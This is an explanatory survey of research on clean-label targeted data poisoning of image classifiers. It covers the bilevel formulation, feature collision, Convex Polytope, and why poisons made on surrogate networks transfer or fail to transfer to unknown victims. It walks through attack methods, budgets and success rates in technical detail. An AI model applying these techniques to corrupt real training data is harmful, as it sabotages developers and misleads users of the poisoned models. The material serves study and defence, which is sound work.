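# Whether optimized data poisons work on unknown networks and training runs

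## What is an optimized poison, and what must it survive?

In data poisoning, an attacker plants altered examples in a model's training data so that the trained model makes a mistake that suits the attacker. Most research uses image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes. Their developers often gather training pictures from the open web, where anyone can post, and rarely inspect them one by one. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 28 organizations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

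An optimized poison is a training image whose pixels an attacker has altered by computation so that a neural network trained on it makes an error the attacker chose. The attacker computes the changes using a network they supply, called the surrogate. The poison must then work on the victim, a network that someone else trains later, perhaps with a different design, settings and random start. A poison that works on such a victim is said to transfer.

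### Five hundred dogs and one bird

In one example from *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), the researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs. The photographs are in colour, measure 32 by 32 pixels, and fall into ten classes such as dog, bird and truck. The researchers picked one bird from the test images as the target, the picture they wanted the victim to get wrong. They altered 500 of the dogs in the training set, which is 1% of all training images. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, apart from a slight shift of the colours, and kept the label "dog" on every altered image.

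The victim trained normally on all 50,000 images. Its accuracy on other test pictures hardly changed, but it tended to classify the bird as a dog. Huang and colleagues repeated the attack for ten birds, with a separate set of poisoned dog images for each, and trained six victims per bird. In most of the 60 runs, the victim classified the bird as a dog.

Poisons like these are clean-label, meaning that a person checking the data would see a dog marked "dog" and accept it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of attack on single targets. The attack is difficult because the labels must be correct. An attacker who controlled the labels could put the bird into the training set, marked "dog", and wait for the network to memorize it.

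The attacker does not alter the bird image, which distinguishes this attack from a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned data train the network to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and the attacker must later add that trigger to the test image. The trigger can work even on images the attacker had not seen when making the poisons. A targeted poison needs no access at test time, but the attacker has to choose the target beforehand.

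### The attack as a two-level problem

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's answers fit the labels. The attacker has a loss too: it is low when the network gives the target the label the attacker wants. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the attack as one minimization inside another. For a single target it reads

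$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

$$\text{with}\quad \|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for the } P \text{ poisoned images, and } \Delta_i=0 \text{ for all others.}$$

Here $F$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The target $x^t$ is the bird, and $y^{\text{adv}}$ is "dog". The $N$ training images $x_i$ have their correct labels $y_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the attacker's change to image $i$. The right-hand part of the first line is ordinary training by an unsuspecting victim, and the left-hand part is the attacker's goal. The bird does not appear in the training loss, so the attacker can influence how the network labels it only through the weights that training reaches.

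To improve a poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how the final weights would move if one pixel changed. For simple models there is an exact answer. If the training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is convex, bowl-shaped with no false bottoms, then training ends where its slope is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\Delta}=-\big(\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\Delta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}.$$

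The matrix to invert, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves in every pair of weights. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explain why this approach is unsuitable for deep networks. With $p$ weights, the inversion takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. The small digit-reading network they attacked has more than 450,000 weights, so its Hessian has some 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid writing out the matrix, but they still assume that training has reached an exact minimum, and deep networks usually stop training well short of one. A deep network's loss also has many minima, and the one a run approaches depends on its starting weights.

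The other route treats training as one long calculation. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of images, and one can in principle trace a pixel's effect through every adjustment. This requires the intermediate weights from every step, and training took about 100,000 steps in the setting of Huang and colleagues. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided storing these weights by cutting training short and then running its steps in reverse. Ten poisons among 1,000 training images raised the error rate of their digit-reading network only slightly, while the same number raised a simple linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. They took this one small experiment as a sign that deep networks might resist poisoning better than other models.

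Papers from around 2020 therefore call the exact problem intractable, but this is no longer entirely true. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute exact gradients through thousands of training steps, for models with billions of weights. Their algorithm saves a few intermediate states and recomputes the others when needed by replaying the training between them. Replaying requires the data order and every other random choice to be fixed, so each gradient applies to one particular run. With standard training procedures, the gradients were often infinite and generally useless, so the researchers had to modify the network and its training to get smooth ones. They tested the method on poisons that lower a classifier's overall accuracy, without a tight limit on pixel changes, so it remains unclear how well it would work with five hundred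 subtly altered dog images and a single target bird.

An exact solution for one run would not be enough for the attacker anyway. Huang and colleagues make this point: the poisons have to work on networks with other random beginnings, so what the attacker really wants to minimize is an average,

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_v(x^t,\theta_v(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big],$$

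taken over the victims $v$ that might come along. Huang and colleagues have in mind an average over random starts and training paths. Nothing stops an attacker from including other architectures and schedules as well, except the cost of training surrogates for them and the need to guess which ones are likely. The practical methods all minimize some cheaper stand-in. Feature collision, for example, makes a poison look like the target to the network's inner layers, and gradient matching makes the poisons push the weights in the direction that a mislabelled target would.

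### What the victim retrains and what the attacker knows

The difficulty of the attack depends first on how much of the network the victim trains on the poisoned data. A classifier consists of a feature extractor, the layers that turn an image into a vector of features, and a final linear layer that draws boundaries between classes in the space of those vectors. In the easiest case for the attacker, the victim downloads a pre-trained feature extractor, freezes it and trains only the last layer for a new task. This is a form of transfer learning, a term unrelated to the transfer of poisons. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim also starts with pre-trained weights but trains all layers. In training from scratch, as in the case of the bird, all layers start at random values.

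In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues tested poisons on a network with a frozen feature extractor and on another whose layers could all change. With the frozen extractor and a choice between dogs and fish, a single poison was enough in all 1,099 trials. This test favoured the attack because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poison. When all layers could change, the attack needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, and reached success rates of up to 60%. The researchers could see why in the features. With the extractor frozen, training can fit a poison only by rotating the class boundary, which may then place the target in the poison's class too. When the early layers could change, training moved the poison's features back among those of its own class and left the boundary almost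 unchanged.

A white-box attacker knows the weights of the victim's network, a grey-box attacker knows only the network's architecture, and a black-box attacker knows neither. White-box access is plausible when the victim builds on a public pre-trained network. It makes little sense when the victim trains from scratch, because the weights do not exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons. Geiping and colleagues therefore assume grey-box access in most of their experiments. Their attacker knows the architecture but not the initial weights, which images are in each batch, or the random changes made to the images during training.

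Papers define "white-box" differently. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, call an attacker white-box if it knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. Under the definition based on knowledge of the victim's weights, the same attacker is grey-box, though well informed, when the victim is trained from scratch.

### Budget, perturbation bound and success rate

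The budget is the share or number of training images that the attacker may alter. Papers usually give it as a percentage, which can mislead if the number of images is missing. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, 1% means 500 poisons for a victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but 25 poisons for a victim that fine-tunes on 2,500 images. When they held the share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, the attacks showed no consistent trend, and two of them swapped ranks.

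The perturbation bound, $\varepsilon$, is the most that the attacker may change any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255 unless stated otherwise. It is used as a proxy for whether a poison looks normal. At a bound of 8, the changes are hard to see. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an extremely noisy airplane image from an earlier attack with a bound of 25.5, and they question whether such images should be called clean. Larger bounds give the attacker more freedom, so a success rate at 16 or 32 is weak evidence of how well the same method would work at 8.

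The success rate is the share of trials in which the trained victim gives the target the label the attacker chose. A trial in which the victim gives the target any other wrong label counts as a failure. Researchers differ in what they count as a trial. On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target and poisons and trained eight victims for each. For most tests, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 independent trials, each with its own target.

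### The datasets and networks in the experiments

Besides CIFAR-10, these experiments often use two larger datasets. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The version of ImageNet they use has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, and most research groups cannot train many surrogates on it.

Most of the experiments use ResNet, VGG or MobileNetV2 networks. A ResNet has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. A VGG network is an older, plainer stack of layers without shortcuts. MobileNetV2 is a compact design for phones and other small devices. The number after "ResNet" or "VGG" is the count of layers, while the "V2" in MobileNetV2 is the version.

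### What can differ between surrogate and victim

Even a victim with the same architecture and settings is a different network, because a random seed determines its initial weights and the order in which images enter the batches. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this randomness using a single bird image as the target. They computed six separate sets of 500 poisoned dog images and trained 300 victims on each. The six sets performed almost identically, but within each set roughly half of the victims misclassified the bird as a dog. The outcome therefore depended far more on chance in the victim's training than on chance in making the poisons.

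Augmentation adds more randomness, because most developers randomly crop, shift or mirror each training image every time they feed it to the network. A pattern that the attacker placed at exact pixels then arrives displaced or reversed. The victim may also use a different optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), step size, schedule for reducing the step size, batch size or length of training. Huang and colleagues made their poisons with a step size of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no augmentation, but a victim has no reason to follow any of these choices.

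The victim network may have a different architecture from the attacker's. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, the attacker computes the poisons on a ResNet-18, and the black-box victims are a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2.

Finally, the attacker controls only the poisons and may not know the rest of the training data. Shafahi and colleagues assumed the attacker knew none of it. Huang and colleagues computed their poisons together with the clean CIFAR-10 images that the victim would use, while the method of Geiping and colleagues needs only the images to be altered and an already trained network. The victim may also collect only some of the poisons, but this need not hurt the attack much. When Huang and colleagues computed 5,000 poisoned dog images together and gave the victims a random 500, the attack worked better than with only 500 computed together.

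## Why does a poison made on one network fail on another?

Xu and colleagues studied a well-informed attacker because attacks computed on surrogates "suffer a severe performance drop". The usual explanation is overfitting. A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that don't appear in new ones. A poison can similarly overfit to the surrogate, because part of the computed change exploits quirks of that one network.

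### Two objectives and the gap between them

The attacker's true objective is the average loss over all possible victims. In short notation, it is

$$J(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathcal{V}}\big[\ell_v(\Delta)\big],$$

where $\ell_v(\Delta)$ is the attacker's loss on victim $v$ after training on the poisoned data, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the distribution of victims. Nobody can compute this average. The attacker therefore trains $m$ surrogates $s_1,\dots,s_m$ and minimizes the average over this sample,

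$$\hat J(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_{s_i}(\Delta),$$

often with $m=1$. Call the result $\hat\Delta$. The difference $J(\hat\Delta)-\hat J(\hat\Delta)$ is a generalization gap, like the one between a model's error on new data and its error on training data, except that networks take the place of data points. If the surrogates are random draws from $\mathcal{V}$, the gap cannot be negative on average, because the attacker chose $\hat\Delta$ for its low loss on exactly these surrogates.

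Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, set up the same pair of objectives for altered test images. They also define a "transferability error", the distance between the attack found and the best one possible. For poisons, with $\Delta^*$ as the minimizer of $J$, their bound becomes

$$J(\hat\Delta)-J(\Delta^*)\;\le\;2\,\sup_{\Delta}\big|J(\Delta)-\hat J(\Delta)\big|.$$

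The proof carries over because it does not depend on what the loss measures. By construction $\hat J(\hat\Delta)\le\hat J(\Delta^*)$, and replacing $\hat J$ by $J$ adds at most one supremum to the bound for each side. More surrogates should shrink the bound, but only if they resemble the victims. For example, a hundred ResNets may still be a poor sample if the victim is a VGG.

Huang and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting. Poisons computed on a single surrogate network fitted its weights at one epoch (one pass through the training data) and failed to make freshly initialized networks predict the wrong label. Their method therefore computes poisons using many partly trained surrogates.

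### Four pixels and three networks

A small example shows how a poison can work perfectly on one network and not at all on another. Suppose an image has four pixels, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and each network reduces it to a single feature. The base image, a dog, is all zeros. The target, a bird, has $x_1=1$ and zeros elsewhere. The attacker can change each pixel of the dog by at most 0.1 and wants the dog's feature to equal the bird's.

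| Image | Surrogate A: $x_1+10x_2$ | Victim B: $x_1+10x_3$ | Victim C: $x_1+10x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target bird | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unaltered dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog with $x_2=0.1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog with $x_2=x_3=0.1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In network A, raising $x_2$ by 0.1 makes the poison and the target identical, so any final layer that labels the poison "dog" must label the bird "dog" too. Network B doesn't use $x_2$, so the poison looks like any other dog there. An attacker with both A and B as surrogates would also raise $x_3$, which makes the poison work on B but has no effect in C.

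All three networks depend on $x_1$, so raising it by 1 would work on each of them, but that is ten times the permitted change and would turn the dog into a copy of the bird. The optimization favours $x_2$ because changing it moves A's feature ten times as far as the same change to $x_1$, and A's loss does not account for other networks ignoring $x_2$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the attacker does not know which of them the victim's features will depend on.

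Real feature extractors differ in a similar way. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, note that a poison close to its target in one feature space may not be close in another. They argue that two networks with the same features would learn the same final linear classifier and so have the same accuracy, but accuracies usually differ. This shows that the features differ, though not by how much. A collision is also hard to achieve because hundreds or thousands of feature values must match at once. Zhu and colleagues thought poisons might still transfer, because Tramèr and colleagues had found that models trained on the same data share some directions in which small changes cause errors. If such directions exist for poisons, an attacker could use them against unseen networks.

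### How gradients affect transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack on one model should carry over to another. They began with test-time attacks, in which the attacker alters a test image and nobody retrains the model. Let $\hat\ell$ be the surrogate's loss on the correct label and $\ell$ the victim's, so that the attacker wants $\ell$ to rise. If the change may have a Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon$ and the loss is nearly linear over that distance, the best move against the surrogate is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along its gradient. The victim's loss then rises by approximately

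$$\Delta\ell\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell^{\top}\nabla_x\ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|}\;=\;\varepsilon\,S\,R,\qquad S=\|\nabla_x\ell\|,\qquad R=\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell^{\top}\nabla_x\ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|}.$$

$S$ is the size of the victim's gradient, which measures how strongly the victim reacts to small changes. $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access, $R$ equals 1 and the attacker gains the full $\varepsilon S$. For the features of networks A and B above, the gradients are $(1,10,0,0)$ and $(1,0,10,0)$, so $R=1/101$. A step computed on A therefore has about 1% of the effect on B that a step computed on B would have.

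Their third measure is the variability of the surrogate's loss when the attacker trains the surrogate on other samples $\mathcal{D}$ of the same kind of data:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2.$$

$V$ does not appear in the formula for $\Delta\ell$. The argument for using it is that a highly variable loss has minima that appear or disappear depending on the training sample, so a minimum found on the surrogate may not exist on the victim.

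For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues replaced $\ell$ with the model's loss on clean validation images after training on the poison. The gradient then has to pass through training, because a pixel affects the validation loss by changing the final weights. They computed the effect on the weights with the inverse-Hessian formula for convex losses. Here $R$ measures whether the same pixel changes would harm both models after each trained on them.

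They tested all three measures for poisoning, but only with small classifiers and with attacks that raised the overall error rate, whereas the bird attack changes the label of a single image. In one test, they added up to 125 poisons to 500 training images of handwritten eights and nines, and repeated this on ten random splits of the data. The surrogates were logistic regression, ridge regression and two kinds of support vector machine (a classifier that places the boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples). Each had a strongly and a weakly regularized version. Regularization penalizes large weights, which makes a model smoother.

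The weakly regularized models had larger gradients than strongly regularized models of the same type, and white-box poisons damaged them more, as $S$ would predict. When alignment was higher, the poisons computed on the surrogate were more similar to those computed on the victim and came closer to doing the same damage. In some pairings, the surrogate's poisons did more damage than the white-box poisons, probably because the smoother surrogate led the optimization to a better minimum.

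Variability mattered less than for test-time attacks. Strongly regularized surrogates worked best for altering test images, but the best surrogates for poisoning generally had about the same regularization as the victim. For the support vector machines, higher variability was even associated with better transfer. A second test, on photographs of faces with 300 training images per run, gave mostly the same results. However, it showed no significant difference in transfer between strongly and weakly regularized surrogates (p-values from 0.11 to 0.75), perhaps because the training sets were so small.

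Demontis and colleagues tested poisons on neural networks but did not use neural networks to craft them. They considered crafting error-raising poisons efficiently for neural networks an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues have since made progress on it with exact gradients. The neural networks were fairly robust to poisons crafted on strongly regularized linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a network with enough capacity can fit an odd-looking poison without changing how it classifies anything else.

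### A decision boundary that does not exist yet

Although one formula covers both kinds of attack, Zhu and colleagues argue that targeted poisoning is harder to transfer than altering a test image. The altered image is usually called an adversarial example, and its maker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t+\delta,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

for a network whose weights $\theta$ stay the same throughout. The attacker may not know $\theta$, but the decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the network's answer switches from one class to another, is already in place. The attacker has only to push the image across it. With permission to send the network queries, the attacker can also train an imitation on its answers and compute the change there.

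A poisoner cannot query the victim network, because it does not exist when the poisons go online. Its weights $\theta(\Delta)$ also depend on the poisons, so the decision boundary moves in response to them. The poisons need to move the boundary so that it changes the label of an image outside the training set, but the training objective only measures how well the network labels the poisons and the clean images. The network can label these correctly without changing the target's label. It might curve the boundary around a poison, or change its features so that the poison again resembles its own class, as Shafahi and colleagues saw when all layers could change. Either may happen when another network is trained, even if neither happened with the surrogate.

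### One dataset, many possible networks

The same data can also lead to many different networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same initial weights, batches and augmentations, but slightly disturbed the weights of one copy at a chosen moment. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two copies to different minima. They concluded that the minima were different because the training loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The loss still rose after they reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, so the copies were probably not the same network with its neurons in a different order.

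The same disturbance had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the step size more slowly at the start made training more stable but did not remove the sensitivity. Pre-trained image networks were far more stable during fine-tuning than networks with random initial weights. This fits the pattern in poisoning, where victims that reuse a pre-trained network are easier to attack than those trained from scratch.

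Two networks at different minima may still give the target the same label, so comparing their predictions gives more direct evidence. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with identical settings but different seeds averaged 94.42% accuracy, and some pairs differed by more than one percentage point. Seeds that did well on one set of test images did no better than average on another, and a model that treats errors on separate images as independent predicted the variation well. The seed therefore affects which images a network gets wrong more than how good it is overall, which matters for a targeted attack because the attack depends on a single image.

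A network's sensitivity to small input changes can vary much more between training seeds than its accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of test images for which one can prove that no small change alters the label. Over ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of up to 28.8% and a range of 83%. In earlier work on ImageNet, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only 0.1% over 50 seeds. The comparison is only suggestive for poisons, because the networks differ and the robustness result concerns changes made at test time.

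He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, call the attacker's problem "re-training uncertainty". They describe the possible victims as the set

$$\Theta_p=\{\theta:\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta;\text{poisoned data})\le\tau\},$$

all weights that fit the poisoned data to within some tolerance $\tau$. Training can end anywhere in this set, and the target's label may differ from one member to the next. Their attack aims at a bad case within the set, a network on which the poison works poorly.

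The analysis of Demontis and colleagues does not extend automatically to deep networks, and one reason is that training can end at many different points. Their poisoning gradient describes how one minimum shifts when a pixel changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of final weights, which the dataset determines. Changing the data changes this distribution, and can alter the spread of outcomes while barely moving the average. The paper also shows that the inverse-Hessian formula can describe such changes under assumptions that do not include convexity. The formula may therefore still be useful for deep networks, but it predicts changes across a population of runs, not whether an attack will succeed on a particular run.

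Within that population, noise from random initial weights and batch composition often overshadows the effect of a single training example, as Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. Some training images had a consistent influence on a particular test image, but such pairs were rare. *f-INE* (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the order of just two images between runs, and three standard methods of estimating influence gave inconsistent scores for the two runs. A poison that transfers must either have the consistent influence that Nguyen and colleagues rarely found in ordinary images or be one of many whose small effects add up.

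The linear approximation may fail as well. Engstrom and colleagues shifted the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images by one small step and then a second in the same direction, and trained a ResNet-9 on each version. They checked whether each weight kept moving the same way. Agreement was poor under standard training procedures, so the slope measured at one point does not reliably predict the effect of a slightly larger change. Wider layers, smaller final outputs and an earlier normalization step made the response smoother with little loss of accuracy. An attacker can build a surrogate with these changes, but the victim has no reason to adopt them.

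### When the attacker knows less

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured what happens when an attacker lacks particular kinds of knowledge. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage, which are the input features the attacker can see, the learning method they know, the training examples they have, and the input features they can change. "Black-box" can cover very different combinations of these. For example, a company may use a well-known architecture but keep its data and some of its input features secret.

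Their poisons transferred better than their altered test images, which at first seems to contradict the claim that poisons transfer worse. When they altered test images of handwritten digits, they succeeded in 80% of cases with full knowledge of the network. Success fell to 10% with a surrogate that had one fewer hidden layer, and to 20% with one that had half as many neurons in its fully connected layers. They then poisoned a CIFAR-10 classifier using up to 64 images per target, each altered to resemble the target in the network's third hidden layer. Success was 70% with full knowledge, 65% with a shallower surrogate and 67% with a narrower one.

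These figures count only attacks that had worked on the attacker's surrogate network, since an attacker would not launch the others. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's network, 78% of the attacks worked on the surrogate and 70% on the victim's. Suciu and colleagues traced this drop to their software, which did not always process the images in the same order.

The two experiments used different data and different networks, which weakens the comparison. More importantly, the CIFAR-10 victim had finished training before the attack. Suciu and colleagues then updated it with batches in which between an eighth and all of the images were poisons, using whichever share worked best. The poisons therefore only had to move an existing decision boundary, during a short update in which they made up much of the data. The experiment is good evidence that poisons can still work after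 a moderate change of architecture under these conditions, but it did not test a victim trained from random weights.

In another experiment, the victim did train from the beginning. It was a linear support vector machine that separated malicious Android apps from harmless ones using 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. To get one particular malicious app classified as harmless, the attacker added some of its features to up to 425 harmless apps in the training data, or 0.5% of the training set. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded half the time. Success fell to 12% when the surrogate had only 60% of the features, and to 3% when it had 20%, although the attack still seemed to work on the surrogate itself more than three-quarters of the time.

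Random training paths cannot explain this failure, because the loss of a linear support vector machine is convex, with a single minimum. The victim used inputs that the surrogate lacked, much as network B uses a pixel that A does not. Hiding features weakened the image attack less. It succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker's side had 39% of each picture cropped away, and 71% of the time with 66% cropped, about the same as with full knowledge. Suciu and colleagues took this to mean that the outer parts of a picture carry less information specific to that picture.

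The rest of the training data also affected success. In two tests on the image classifier, the attacker had 80% of the victim's training images and added others of the same kind. The success rate was 69% when the surrogate trained on a total of 45,000 images and 62% when it trained on 50,000. Suciu and colleagues think the larger collection led the attacker to choose more starting images that had no counterpart in the victim's data. The victim's training set would then lack the clean images that had helped those poisons work on the surrogate.

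## Does surrounding the target with poisons help them transfer?

Three attacks from 2018 to 2020 compute poisons for a victim that reuses a pre-trained network. Each places the poisons in feature space so that a last layer trained to label them will label the target the same way. Feature collision moves every poison onto the target. Convex Polytope lets the poisons lie further away as long as they surround the target, and Bullseye Polytope also puts the target at their centre. The two later attacks transfer better than feature collision, but most of the evidence comes from small tests on one pair of classes, with 12 or 18 surrogate networks.

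### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image $b$, which belongs to the class they want the victim to output, and compute the poison

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x^t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature extractor and $x^t$ is the target. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's, the second keeps its pixels close to the base image $b$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The computation alternates between a gradient step of size $\lambda$, which reduces the distance in feature space and gives an image $\hat x$, and a step that mixes $\hat x$ with the base image, $x\leftarrow(\hat x+\lambda\beta b)/(1+\lambda\beta)$.

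In Shafahi and colleagues' test on dogs and fish, the class boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. The attack never failed, even when they replaced the second term with a perturbation bound of only 2. However, the attacker knew the victim's feature extractor exactly.

To attack unknown victims, Zhu and colleagues extended the method to $k$ poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ and $m$ surrogates with extractors $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$:

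$$L_{\text{FC}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\|\phi_i(p_j)-\phi_i(x^t)\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x^t)\|^2}.$$

The division prevents a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. Every poison now has to collide with the target in every surrogate, and the optimization often achieved this by making the target visible in the poison. When Zhu and colleagues tried to get a picture of a fish classified as a hook, a fish's tail appeared in one of the poisoned hook images and almost a whole fish in another, which a person checking the data could notice.

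### Convex Polytope

Zhu and colleagues therefore loosened the requirement. The target's features only have to be a weighted average of the poisons' features:

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\{c_j^{(i)}\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}\phi_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x^t)\|^2},\qquad c_j^{(i)}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j}c_j^{(i)}=1,\quad \|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. It is a line segment for two points, a triangle for three and a polytope in general. The loss is zero when the target lies anywhere inside it. Each surrogate has its own weights $c_j^{(i)}$, so the target may lie in different parts of the polytope in different networks.

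The computation starts with the base images and equal weights. Each iteration finds the best weights for the current poisons in each surrogate, takes one gradient step on the poisons' pixels, and cuts back any change larger than $\varepsilon$. Zhu and colleagues ran up to 4,000 iterations.

They justified the objective with a proposition about linear classifiers. Write $z_j=\phi(p_j)$ for the poisons' features and $z_t=\phi(x^t)$ for the target's. According to the proposition, these two statements are equivalent:

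1. Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the label $\ell$ also gives the target the label $\ell$.
2. The target is a weighted average of the poisons, $z_t=\sum_j c_jz_j$ with $c_j\ge0$ and $\sum_jc_j=1$.

The second statement implies the first because the region where a linear classifier predicts $\ell$ is convex. The classifier computes a score $w_c^\top z+b_c$ for each class $c$ and picks the highest. The points where $\ell$ scores higher than one other class form a half-space, so the points where it scores higher than every other class form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. If this region contains the poisons, it also contains all their weighted averages, including the target.

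For the other direction, suppose the target lies outside the polytope, and let $u$ be the point of the polytope closest to it. Define

$$f(z)=(u-z_t)^\top(z-u).$$

At the target, $f(z_t)=-\|u-z_t\|^2$, which is negative. The straight path from $u$ to any poison $z_j$ stays inside the polytope, so no point on it is closer to the target than $u$. Half the squared distance to the target therefore cannot fall at the start of this path. Its slope there is $f(z_j)$, so $f(z_j)\ge0$. Adding $\tfrac12\|u-z_t\|^2$ to $f$ gives a linear function that is positive at every poison and negative at the target. A classifier based on this function separates the poisons from the target, so the first statement fails. The published proof sets the slope to exactly zero, which is not true of every poison, but the argument holds as long as the slope is not negative.

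### When the guarantee holds

The proposition guarantees success against a victim if the target lies inside the polytope in the victim's features as well as the surrogates', the trained victim gives every poison the attacker's label, and the features stay fixed during training.

A small example shows how easily the target can slip out. Suppose a surrogate has two features, and the poisons lie at $(-2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ with the target at $(0,0)$, halfway between them. No straight boundary can put both poisons on one side and the target on the other. In the victim, everything is in the same place except the second poison, which lies at $(2,-0.5)$. The distance from the target to the segment between the poisons is now

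$$\frac{|4\cdot(-1)-(-1.5)\cdot 2|}{\sqrt{4^2+1.5^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{18.25}}\approx0.23.$$

Suppose the victim assigns the attacker's label wherever $0.375z_1+z_2>0.125$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two features. The left side equals 0.25 for both poisons, so they get the attacker's label, but it equals 0 for the target, which keeps its own label.

With real networks, such a miss is almost unavoidable. Five poisons span at most four dimensions of a feature space that has hundreds or thousands, so a small shift in nearly any direction takes the target off the polytope. The attack may still work, because training won't necessarily find a classifier that separates the target from the poisons. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attack always succeeds if the target is within some distance $\rho$ of where it should be. With feature collision, the target then has to be within $\rho$ of the nearest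 poison, whereas Convex Polytope allows a much larger region, since the target can be within $\rho$ of any point of the polytope.

### Five ships and fifty frogs

Zhu and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained surrogates and victims on 48,000 of the images, then fine-tuned the victims on 500 others, 50 from each class. They poisoned five of the 50 ships, or 1% of the fine-tuning set, to make the victim classify a target frog as a ship, and repeated the attack for 50 frogs. The perturbation bound was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is large enough to leave visible noise.

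In the main comparison, the attacker had 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures. Of the eight victim networks, six shared an architecture with the surrogates but had different random seeds, and the other two, a ResNet18 and a DenseNet121, had architectures the attacker had not used. Only the last layer was retrained, with settings chosen to make it overfit the 500 images, since the proposition requires the victim to fit the poisons. Feature collision never exceeded a 50% success rate against any victim, while Convex Polytope approached or exceeded 50% against most.

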